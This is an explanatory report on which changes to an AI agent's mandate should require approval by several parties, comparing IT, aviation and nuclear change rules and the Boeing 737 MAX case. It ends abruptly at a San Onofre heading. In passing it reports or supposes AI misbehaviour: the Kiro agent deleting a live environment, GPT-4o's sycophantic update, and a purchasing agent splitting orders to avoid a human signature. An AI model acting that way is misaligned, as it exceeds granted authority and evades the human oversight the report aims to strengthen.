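# Which changes to an AI system's mandate should require approval by several parties

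## What is an AI system's mandate, and why must a rule say which changes need several approvers?

The mandate of an AI system is the purpose, permissions, limits and degree of independence that people have granted to it. The idea matters most for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a database, a web browser or a payment account. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu trace all of an agent's authority back to a person or organisation that held the right to act and passed some of it on.

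An AI system's mandate changes when its owners raise a spending limit, connect a tool, replace the underlying model or roll the system out to more sites. Some of these changes are too consequential for one employee to approve alone, but many do not need group approval. An organisation that wants several people to agree on the consequential ones needs a written rule for identifying them.

This report uses an invented example throughout, an AI purchasing agent at one hospital. Its purpose is to buy the hospital's supplies, and it may read suppliers' catalogues and use the ordering system. It drafts orders and places them alone up to a limit of 5,000 euros each. A person signs anything larger, so the agent's independence depends on the size of the order.

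### Permission, capability, exposure and reach

A permission is an action, tool or body of data that people allow the system to use. A permission that names only the tool is usually too broad. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends naming the operation too, such as read-only access to particular rows of a table. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says a grant should specify the resource, the allowed operation, bounds on values, an expiry date, whether the holder may pass the grant on, and any approval it requires. AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents, uses "mandate" more narrowly, to mean content that a user approves before the agent acts.

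An AI system's permissions can differ from the mandate people had in mind. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that the agent deleted and recreated the environment, and a customer-facing service went down for 13 hours. Amazon disputes much of this report. It blames misconfigured access controls, not AI, and says the event affected only one cost-reporting service in one region. But Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators. Neither account mentions anyone deciding that a coding agent should be able to delete that environment.

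Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. Computer security also uses the word for a token that carries a permission, as does *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil distinguishes what an agent can do from what it may do. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability on a five-level scale, and the rating caps the independence they may consider. They then choose a level of independence at or below the cap, based on the potential impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable for them. The company's own data-engineering agent rated high on capability but was deliberately given a lower level of independence. Human organisations routinely do the same with employees who could do a job unaided but must still ask first. An employee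 generally knows the rule, but Bucci and Lu warn that software without an access control acts up to the limit of what it can do.

An AI system can become more or less independent without any change in its permissions or capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) shows this by moving an agent through five levels of autonomy while keeping the model, the tools, the computer and the user's request the same. Zheng and colleagues' own scale runs from an agent that acts only when a person calls it to one that makes and executes decisions under policies people set beforehand.

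Exposure is how many copies of the system are running, how many users, places and decisions they affect, and how much is at stake. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The same change in an office assistant with fifty users would have been a nuisance.

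Reach is what the system can actually bring about, given its permissions, capability and exposure together. It can exceed what any single grant suggests. If one permission lets an agent read confidential files and another lets it post to a public website, each may look reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent publish the files. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) lists this kind of combination among the ways delegated authority fails, and attributes the failure to nobody reviewing the grants together.

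A change in circumstances can also change the effect of an agent's authority, even if nobody changes the agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose owners tested it under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions. The model, strategy, tools and credentials stay the same, but the justification for letting the agent trade alone no longer holds. Shajari proposes reducing the agent's authority, for instance by limiting it to smaller positions or to recommendations only.

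### Approving a change and approving an action

When a manager signs a 7,000-euro order that the purchasing agent has drafted, the manager approves one action under the agent's existing mandate. When the hospital raises the agent's limit, it approves every future order that the new limit will cover, including orders nobody has thought of yet. The two decisions can look almost identical on a screen. For example, Kiro's permission prompt, which Giri and Raina (2026) show in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, offers "Allow once" and "Create allow rule" side by side. A programmer probably gives either choice the same amount of thought, although "Allow once" approves a single action and "Create allow rule" changes the agent's mandate.

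Security standards already distinguish approval of actions from approval of changes. SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US standards agency NIST, includes several called "dual authorization". myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces one for actions, which requires two authorised people to approve a privileged command before it runs. myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* reproduces one for changes, which requires two qualified people to approve and implement any change to selected parts of a system. The second control leaves a blank for those parts, so each organisation must decide which changes need two approvers.

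Whether an approval still holds also depends on the mandate in force when the action happens. In Shajari's scheme, each version of an agent's authority has a number. If the agent receives approval for an order under version 41 and its owners' system cuts the trading limit before the order goes out, the current version becomes 42. The gateway then refuses the old approval, and someone has to authorise the order again.

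Changes to the mandate matter more as agents get faster. Nobody can read every action of a system that takes thousands an hour, so Bucci and Lu argue that oversight has to move from single actions to the limits that people set in advance. They want any expansion of authority to go through explicit review. If people exercise most of their control through these limits, anyone who can change them without another person's approval holds most of that control.

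To recognise an expansion, people must compare a change with a baseline version of the system and its mandate. Shajari writes A ⪯ B when authority A is no more permissive than authority B in any dimension that the rules govern, so every request that satisfies A also satisfies B. A move from A to a strictly more permissive B is an expansion, and the reverse is a contraction. Many changes are neither. If a hospital doubled its agent's order limit but removed half the suppliers from its list, it would loosen one dimension and tighten another, which Shajari calls a lateral reconfiguration. A rule that covers only "expansions" leaves it unclear whether these mixed changes need review, and a proposer who wants to avoid review can describe just the tightened part and still be truthful.

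Multi-party approval is a rule that a change takes effect only when a set number of separate people or bodies agree, for example two of three named officers. It guards against a dishonest insider and makes it more likely that someone will notice an honest mistake. The guidance reproduced on myctrl.tools suggests rotating the duty, so that a pair of approvers has less opportunity to collude, and weighing the risk of delay where public safety needs an immediate response. "Separate" also needs a technical definition. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), one company's proposal for approving single agent actions, includes checks that the approvers are different people with different cryptographic keys, that each has an admitted role, and that enough of them have signed. The discussion from here on assumes that a sound panel of this kind exists,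 but the panel can judge only the changes that reach it.

### The two errors of a trigger

A trigger is a condition that sends a change to multi-party approval. A change that meets any trigger is a major change. All others are minor changes, which the ordinary operator can make. These labels describe only how a change is approved, so a major change may be harmless and a minor one dangerous. A miss is a dangerous change treated as minor, and a false alarm is a harmless change sent for multi-party approval. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns of similar problems when regulators treat very different agents alike: "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps".

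Moving a threshold reduces either false alarms or misses and increases the other. Only a criterion that tracks danger more closely can reduce both. False alarms are also easier to notice, because the people they annoy complain, while a miss leaves no record of a meeting and may do no harm for months. An organisation that adjusts its trigger in response to complaints will therefore tend to require several approvers for fewer changes.

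Even a rule that sends every change to the panel, which in principle misses nothing, needs a criterion for what counts as a change. The hospital's suppliers update their catalogues constantly, and the agent orders differently as a result. If a new price list counts, the panel will be in constant session, and if it doesn't, somebody has already decided which changes matter. Constant requests would also tire the approvers. Giri and Raina report one week of Amazon's internal data on interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line version. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. In 13.4% of sessions, the user had switched on "trust-all-tools" from the start, so Kiro did not ask.

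The vendor published those figures when launching a product meant to reduce the prompts, and they concern single actions. A panel that reviews changes would get requests less often. The 97.1% approval rate also does not prove that anyone approved something unsafe, since most of the requests may have been harmless. The 13.4% is more telling. Bucci, Caballero and Karp explain that when every action needs the same check regardless of consequence, people grant the agent broad authority so that the interruptions stop. Switching on "trust-all-tools" is itself a large change to the agent's mandate, and a single tired person makes it. A universal rule can therefore lead to misses as well as excessive review.

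The opposite approach is to trust people to raise any change that seems important to them. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new line in its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before any conversation. The line told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. As Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". If that account is right, the employee didn't think the change needed approval and wasn't trying to hide it. When people only have to raise changes that seem important to them, the person who most wants a change decides whether anyone else hears of it.

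Three months later, xAI had a second incident that looked similar but had a different cause. Grok brought up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised modification. This time xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's statement that someone had circumvented it. The rule covered the change, but xAI did not enforce it adequately. In a text that VentureBeat printed, xAI announced checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. Whether a rule of this type applies depends on what someone is changing, so nobody has to judge how much the change matters.

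A rule that requires several approvers only for changes that seem important can fail even when the people judging importance are expert and acting in good faith. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle", so it did not announce it in advance. The update did go through review. Offline evaluations looked good and a trial with a small number of users went well, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway. Its early assessment was that several adjustments, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the damage in combination. Similarly, many small changes can add up to a large one without any of them triggering the requirement for several approvers. OpenAI later wrote that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, which, taken literally, leads back to reviewing everything.

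A workable rule therefore has to state in advance which changes need several approvers, in terms that people can apply the same way even when they disagree about a change's importance. It may come with a list of pre-approved changes, which the panel allows as long as they stay within written limits. It may also come with a cumulative ledger, a running total of all changes since the last full approval.

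Over one year, staff propose five changes to the hospital's purchasing agent:

- a higher limit on the orders it may place alone;
- a newer model in place of the present one;
- a tool for sending and receiving email;
- use at ten hospitals instead of one;
- no human signature on large orders.

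## How do established fields separate major changes from minor ones?

IT, aircraft design and nuclear power each have a written test for deciding which changes to an approved system need a new approval. The hospital could borrow from these tests to sort the five changes to its purchasing agent, but the three fields' approval procedures would be less useful. In US aviation and nuclear power the extra approver is a government agency, and in IT it is often one manager or an automated check, so none of these procedures could be copied directly for a panel.

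### IT operations

ITIL is a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. Its definition of a change, reproduced in IT Process Maps' *Change Management*, covers adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect those services, including documents and arrangements with suppliers. Staff put each change into one of three classes. A standard change is low-risk and routine, follows a known procedure, and is authorised in advance. An emergency change is one staff must make immediately, for instance to end a major incident. Every other change is a normal change.

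*ITSM for high-velocity teams*, published by Atlassian, which sells software for this work, lists adding storage and replacing a failing router with an identical one as standard changes. Its examples of normal changes range from a data centre switch, which is high-risk, to small jobs that automated checks can clear quickly. The three classes therefore separate routine changes from unusual ones, and an unusual change may still be trivial. Staff have to assess the risk of each normal change to find the dangerous ones, and many organisations subdivide the class, with "major" as one subdivision.

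Large organisations often have a change advisory board, a group of experts who consider high-impact changes. The board only advises, although it has a reputation as a gatekeeper. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university IT department's account of ITIL 4, assigns the decision to a "change authority" and notes that ITIL 4 encourages organisations to spread this role out, for example to colleagues who review each other's work. ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* links this to the renaming of "change management" as "change enablement" and to impatience with approval boards and long review cycles. Copying the advisory board would therefore not give several people a veto.

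The current edition, ITIL Version 5, dates from 2026. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained* quotes the edition's glossary, which defines change enablement as assessing risks properly, authorising changes and managing a schedule, "in order to maximize the number of successful service and product changes". That aim gives an IT department a reason to keep its list of standard changes long. The descriptions above reflect earlier editions, because the new definition does not mention the three classes and ITIL's owner, PeopleCert, planned to publish the detailed guides in the second half of 2026.

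Under these definitions, all five of the hospital's proposals would probably be normal changes, since none is a routine job with a known procedure. ITIL would require someone to assess them, but it doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Section 21.93 of the federal aviation regulations classifies changes to that design as minor or major. According to eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on the product's weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics, or any other characteristic that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major.

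To apply the test, a designer works out how the change would affect each characteristic. The change is major if it would appreciably affect any one of them. For a major change, the applicant must supply supporting data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the regulations, and sign a statement that they do. A minor change can go ahead under a method the FAA accepts, before the applicant sends the agency any supporting data.

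The test depends only on whether an effect is appreciable, so it covers improvements as well as deterioration. A modification that made a wing appreciably stronger would be major. The same approach would cover a mixed change to the purchasing agent, such as a higher order limit with a shorter list of suppliers, because both effects would count. But a hospital that used such a test would also have to convene its panel to add a second human signature, even though that change usually wouldn't need the panel's review.

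The regulation classifies changes that affect noise separately. Any voluntary change to a large transport aircraft or a jet that *may* increase its noise is an "acoustical change", whether it is minor or major in other respects. The regulation has similar labels for emissions and fuel efficiency. The threshold for noise is lower than for airworthiness, since a possible increase is enough, but there are exceptions, such as certain engine changes on jets that last no more than 90 days. The hospital could likewise classify changes that affect patient data separately. A change that hardly affects purchasing might still need a privacy review, and staff would not have to rate its effects on privacy and money on a single scale.

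Some changes are too extensive to be approved even as major changes. Under eCFR section 21.19, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, an applicant needs a new certificate if the FAA finds that a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it requires "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". If engineers would have to check nearly everything again, too little of the old evidence still applies for the original approval to serve as a baseline. The same would be true if the hospital wanted its purchasing agent to schedule operations, because almost nothing the panel had learned about buying gloves would help it judge the new system.

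A new certificate can also subject an applicant to safety standards quite different from those that applied to the original aircraft. The FAA has explained that its predecessor agency required a new certificate only for quite extensive changes, to relieve applicants of this burden. The FAA also noted a trend towards fewer designs that need one. When the highest category of change is burdensome, everyone involved has a reason to keep changes just below it.

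### The dispute over "appreciable"

Section 21.93 does not define "appreciable", and people in the industry have argued about the word for years. In 2009 the FAA issued a draft advisory circular, a document that offers an acceptable way to comply with a regulation. AIN's *FAA Seeks Analysis of Major/Minor STC Changes* (2009) reported that the agency wanted to help applicants for supplemental type certificates, which are approvals to modify an existing design, tell major changes from minor ones. The draft did not define "appreciable" either, but it proposed that applicants analyse how a modification might affect the aircraft's systems, including the ways it could fail.

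The Modification and Replacement Parts Association (MARPA), which represents makers of replacement parts, objected to the draft. In MARPA's *New Proposed Standards for Distinguishing Major / Minor Changes in Type Design*, the aviation lawyer Jason Dickstein argued that the regulation had never required anyone to prove that a minor change was minor. The draft would apparently require a company to do so even when the answer was obvious. He wrote that a formal analysis of a replacement part made under a licensing agreement, for example, would waste resources.

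Other trade associations criticised the method. ASA (2009), which represents aviation suppliers, called failure modes "divorced" from the distinction in the regulation. The Aeronautical Repair Station Association (2009) insisted that an applicant must judge a change by its effect on the listed characteristics, and therefore on the product. The two methods can give opposite answers because one considers how much depends on the part and the other considers how much the change alters the product. Suppose a company makes a bolt to the same specification as the original, for a place where a broken bolt would bring down the aircraft. The new bolt has no appreciable effect on the listed characteristics, but an applicant who considers only what would happen if the bolt failed might call it a major change.

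AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* quotes MARPA's complaint that the FAA's draft circular "appeared to introduce more uncertainty into the compliance equation". MARPA feared that some parts would need a supplemental certificate even though they were clearly not major changes. In the edited version that MARPA (2009) proposed, the applicant classifies the change and an FAA office reviews the classification. On 1 April 2010, the FAA emailed commenters that it would rewrite the circular and planned a new draft for later that year (AviationPros, *FAA Withdraws Major Design Change Guidance for Overhaul*).

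MARPA's members would have paid for the extra analysis, so they had an interest in keeping more changes minor. Their objection to proving the obvious is still fair, and it applies to any rule that requires a study before a change can count as minor. But a careless or overconfident proposer would also describe a dangerous change as "obviously minor". The FAA was also trying to fix a real problem. Dickstein himself acknowledged that an advisory committee had found that the existing wording did not give the public objective standards.

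The FAA's 2023 notice of a draft policy, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, covers transport category airplanes. Under the draft, a design change that materially alters safety-critical information would have an appreciable effect on airworthiness and so could not be minor. Applicants would no longer have to argue about the size of that effect, although they could still argue about whether the alteration was material. A rulemaking committee has also recommended that the FAA develop a "multi-factor objective method" for applying its existing criteria for classifying changes.

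### US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a nuclear plant based partly on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses possible accidents. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), governs when an operator may change what the report describes without first getting a licence amendment.

The operator first determines whether the proposal counts as a change, meaning that it adds, modifies or removes something in a way that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The rule covers procedures as well as equipment, including the actions that the safety report assumes human operators will take and how quickly they will respond. A plant that replaced one of those people with software would therefore have to consider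 the rule even if it changed no equipment.

Next, the operator checks the technical specifications, which form part of the licence. A proposal that requires a change to them needs a licence amendment, whatever its effect on risk. If the specifications can stay as they are, the operator goes through eight questions:

1. Would the change cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report has already evaluated?
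2. Would it cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an evaluated malfunction of equipment important to safety?
3. Would it cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an evaluated accident?
4. Would it cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an evaluated malfunction?
5. Could it make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report?
6. Could it make possible a malfunction of safety equipment with a different result from any in the report?
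7. Would it exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material?
8. Would it depart from the method of evaluation that the report used to establish the design or analyse its safety?

If the answer to any of the eight questions is yes, the operator must obtain an amendment before making the change. If all the answers are no, the operator can go ahead, but it must keep a written explanation of why no amendment was necessary and send the NRC summaries at least every two years. Inspectors can use these records to find dangerous changes that an operator wrongly treated as minor.

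The question about methods of evaluation concerns the safety analysis rather than the plant itself. An operator could make a plant slightly less safe while switching to a more favourable calculation, and report an improvement. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a July 2026 proposal from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that in 1997 the agency's staff held that results from two different methods were not a valid comparison. An operator had to analyse the plant before and after the change using the same valid method. The rule does allow a modified method if its results are conservative or essentially the same, and a new method if the NRC has approved it for that use.

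The NRC adopted the basis of the current wording in 1999 because operators had applied the previous criteria inconsistently. "Minimal" still requires judgment, much as "appreciable" does. The 2026 proposal would let operators use figures from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. The main figures are the frequencies of reactor core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. An operator could use small changes in these figures to answer the questions about accident frequency and the likelihood of malfunctions. The model would have to cover the change fully and have been accepted by the NRC in an earlier application, and the plant would have to keep its safety margins and its layers of independent protection.

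This is still a proposal. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for comments. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the agency hoped to have a final rule ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Four kinds of test

The rules in these fields combine four kinds of test. A fixed list names changes that count as major or minor whatever their size. A measured-effect test compares the system before and after the change. A broken-assumption test checks whether something the original approvers relied on would stop being true. A default classification applies to cases that remain unclear.

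| Test | ITIL | US aircraft | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Standard changes, authorised in advance | Changes to safety-critical information (2023 draft policy) | Changes to the technical specifications |
| Measured effect | Risk assessment of normal changes | Appreciable effect on weight, balance and other characteristics | More than a minimal increase in frequency, likelihood or consequences |
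| Broken assumption | None in the three classes | Certification assumptions that no longer hold | New types of accident, new results of malfunctions |
| Default | Normal | Major | Operator may proceed, with written reasons |

The aviation entry for broken assumptions comes from section 21.101, which determines which edition of the safety standards a changed aircraft must meet, not whether the change is major or minor.

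The hospital can see how the tests differ by applying each to one of its five proposals, which would remove the human signature from orders above 5,000 euros.

A fixed list works well for this proposal if somebody has thought of it. If the list includes "removing any step at which a person must approve an order", the proposal is major and nobody needs to estimate anything. But people can often get the same result another way. The hospital could keep the signature rule and raise the agent's limit from 5,000 euros to 5 million, so that practically no order would need a signature. A list can also include increases in the limit, but its author has to foresee each route. A list of minor changes is safer in this respect, because any change its author forgot does not count as minor.

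The result of a measured-effect test depends on what the hospital measures. Suppose orders above 5,000 euros make up 60% of its spending. Removing the signature raises the share that the agent can spend alone from 40% to 100%, which is clearly an appreciable effect. But suppose staff instead measure mistakes, in a three-month trial where a manager looks at every large order but does not intervene. The agent places 90 large orders, all of them correct, and staff report that removing the signature has no appreciable effect.

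That conclusion is much too strong. If each order has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the probability of 90 correct orders in a row is (1 − *p*)⁹⁰, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 3.3%. At the 95% confidence level, the trial is therefore compatible with an error rate of one large order in thirty, or about one bad order a month. It also provides little evidence about rare events, such as a supplier deliberately deceiving the agent. Measured tests work best for effects that are frequent or easy to calculate, but human signatures are required largely because of rare and expensive cases.

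The nuclear questions reduce this problem by separating likelihood from consequences. The agent would draft wrong orders as often as before, so the likelihood of a malfunction would not rise, but the consequences would be worse. A wrong draft used to irritate a manager for a minute, and it would now commit the hospital to a purchase. An analyst who asked only how often the agent made mistakes would miss this change.

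A broken-assumption test flags the proposal without any measurement if the original approvers wrote down what they were relying on. If their approval records that "a person checks every order above 5,000 euros before the hospital is committed to it", removing the signature makes that sentence false. The test also covers the 5-million-euro limit, which the list left out. If the approvers recorded only the limit and the signature, without the reasons for them, staff would have to guess which facts mattered. But if they recorded everything, the panel would get false alarms. For example, an assumption that the agent places about 400 orders a month would fail in the first bad flu season.

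This test can also detect problems that involve no formal change. A manager who takes over three more departments may begin to sign large orders without reading them, so a signature no longer shows that someone has reviewed the order. Because nobody has proposed a change, no trigger will apply unless staff check the assumptions periodically as well as when a proposal arrives.

The default matters if staff still can't agree on whether a change is minor. One staff member might argue that managers approve nearly all large orders anyway, and another that the few they stop are the reason for requiring their approval. Under a rule like section 21.93, a change that doesn't qualify as minor is major, so the panel would hear the proposal. Section 50.59 appears to favor going ahead, since an operator may proceed when no question produces a "yes". The duty to write down reasons partly offsets this,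 because an operator that cannot explain its answer has no proper basis for proceeding.

A default doesn't help when people are confident but wrong, and it needs a definition of "unclear". For example, some expert testers had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic update. If one reviewer's doubt is enough to make a case unclear, a default would have sent that update to a panel. If a majority of reviewers or the person in charge of the launch can resolve doubts, it probably would not have. The hospital would do better to write down that any reviewer's stated objection makes a change major. Even then, somebody has to apply the tests honestly. The disputes over the Boeing 737 MAX and the San Onofre nuclear plant were largely about how the companies involved had applied such tests.

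For the signature, a fixed list and a broken-assumption test are more dependable than measurement. They take little effort to apply, and neither requires a trial long enough to reveal rare errors. A measured test is more useful for deciding how much to raise a spending limit.

### Where the analogy to AI is weak

An aircraft designer can weigh a new part and calculate its effect on the aircraft's balance before anyone flies with it. Reliability, which section 21.93 also lists, takes longer to establish, and the phrase "other characteristics affecting the airworthiness" leaves the list open. Engineers know most of the characteristics that matter and have accepted ways of measuring them, but the industry still could not agree on what "appreciable" meant.

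People often cannot list an AI model's relevant characteristics in advance. If the hospital replaces the model behind its purchasing agent, staff can test whether the new one reads catalogues accurately and stays within the order limit. They may not think to test whether it gives in more easily to a pushy supplier, or splits a large order into several small ones to avoid the signature. A finding of "no appreciable effect" would then cover only the characteristics they had tested.

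A numerical threshold like the one in the nuclear proposal requires detailed knowledge of how a system can fail. Core damage frequency is useful because engineers have spent decades developing the models that produce it, and even then the NRC would accept the figure only from a model that covers the change in question. Nobody has a comparable model of how a purchasing agent might fail. The NRC recognises a milder version of this problem in its own field, since new reactor designs often lack the experimental data available for existing plants.

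Its proposed solution is to approve an operator's process for showing that a method of analysis is credible, so that the operator can update the method without a full review each time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adds that one generic process would not suit every method, so each would need its own approved version. A hospital panel could similarly approve a procedure for testing new models instead of fully reviewing each one. But a reactor operator can check a model's predictions against measured temperatures and pressures, whereas the hospital would need evidence that good test results predict good behaviour in actual purchasing, and a few hundred past orders don't provide much.

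The requirement to use the same method before and after a change is easier to apply to AI systems. If staff test the current model on last year's cases and its replacement on new ones, they can't tell whether a better score comes from the model or from easier cases. They should run both models on the same cases, with the same tools and instructions. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't make the list of characteristics more complete.

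The analogy is also stronger for some of the hospital's proposals than for others. Staff can count the euros in a spending limit, the hospitals that use the agent and the orders that need a signature, so thresholds like those in aviation can work for these. They can't count the possible effects of an email tool or a new model, but they can easily see that somebody has proposed one. Rules for an AI system therefore have to rely more on a fixed list of changes than rules for an aircraft do. For example, the hospital can list "replacing the model" as a change that goes to the panel, even if it cannot measure what a new model will do.

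## Who decides how a change is classified, and how do major changes escape review?

Even with a clear list of major changes, someone has to decide whether a particular proposal is on it, and this is usually the party that wants the change. A US aircraft manufacturer classifies its own design changes, and a nuclear operator answers the eight questions about its own plant. At the hospital, the purchasing manager who wants the email tool would probably fill in the form.

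It is practical for the proposer to classify a change, because the proposer knows it best and there are often too many changes for anyone else to sort. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014) reports about 475 screenings per reactor each year, in which the operator decides whether a change needs the eight questions. Only about five changes per reactor went on to the questions.

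The person proposing a change has a reason to call it minor, because a review burdens them and delays the change. The review panel can't fully correct for this, however good its members are, because it never sees a dangerous change that somebody has called minor.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing chose to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. There was too little room for them under the wings, so engineers mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engine thrust could now push the nose up further, towards a stall. In one manoeuvre required for certification, the pilots' control column also did not resist as smoothly as the rules demand.

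Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When MCAS calculated that the angle of attack was too high, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots.

The fullest official account of what happened next is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. As first designed, MCAS could activate only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at those speeds too and to move the stabiliser by up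 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. False sensor readings caused it to push the nose of one aircraft down repeatedly in October 2018 and that of another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The FAA reviewed the Boeing MAX as a new version of an approved aircraft and amended the type certificate, so Boeing did not pass the aircraft off as a minor change. The classification error was within that project, and concerned whether MCAS was a new function or part of an old one.

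Technically, MCAS belonged to an existing system called Speed Trim. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to keep the name MCAS inside the company, but "externally we would communicate it as an addition to Speed Trim". The motive was financial, according to an entry in Boeing's tracking database, because every new buzzword meant changes to manuals and training that cost Boeing and the airlines money. The employees took the plan to an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, who agreed to it.

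The 2016 redesign made the old description much less adequate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, later found that nobody had updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover MCAS at low speeds. A few hours after Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

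The FAA knew about MCAS. Boeing told the committee that its employees had disclosed the system by name over many years and had expressly called it "new". It also said it had told regulators about the low-speed expansion, and that FAA personnel had watched the expanded version work in flight tests. But the international panel found that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments, which made it hard for FAA staff to recognise what the system could do. The project produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the aircraft, none specifically about MCAS. The panel thought FAA staff who knew the details would probably have required one.

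The FAA also delegated much of its review to Boeing, including 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016. It had originally kept approval of two safety analyses related to MCAS, but delegated both in the last few months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

The 2013 documents are good evidence of why Boeing's employees chose their description, but weaker evidence that it caused the FAA to overlook the expansion three years later, because the agency had other sources of information and used them poorly. The committee also saw a draft FAA review, written after the first crash, that identified gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". If the draft was right, Boeing could comply with the rules and still leave the regulator with outdated information.

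The hospital's purchasing manager could create a similar problem by describing the email tool as "an addition to the ordering system". The description would be true, because the agent would use the tool to place orders, but the panel might never ask who else the agent could email.

### A duty to disclose

After the crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers of transport category airplanes to give the FAA "safety critical information", even if the FAA has delegated the certification work to them. They must also disclose any newly discovered information or change to a design or analysis that would materially alter what they have submitted. The FAA based its draft policy for classifying design changes on this duty.

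The legal definition covers any system that, without a command from the flight crew, operates a safety-critical function needed to control the airplane or changes its flight path or airspeed. It also covers handling that would violate the regulations if software did not correct it. MCAS fits both descriptions closely. A manufacturer can tell whether software moves a control surface without the pilots' command, and doesn't have to estimate how dangerous that is. Boeing would very likely have had to report the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees as a material alteration.

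The definition also covers failures that the manufacturer "anticipates or has concluded" would be hazardous or catastrophic. This part is easier to escape, because a manufacturer that underestimates a failure may not report it under that heading. Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as serious enough to require a second sensor. Yet in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to one and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never told the FAA about this, because no specific rule required it to.

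Under the draft policy, the certificate holder still classifies its own changes. The policy is an improvement because the holder must disclose certain facts whichever classification it chooses. A hospital could easily adopt the same arrangement. Staff would send the panel a monthly statement of the agent's spending limit, tools, data access, model version and number of sites, including any changes they had called minor. The panel members would have to read it, and the FAA's experience with MCAS suggests that one named person should receive the whole statement.

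### San Onofre

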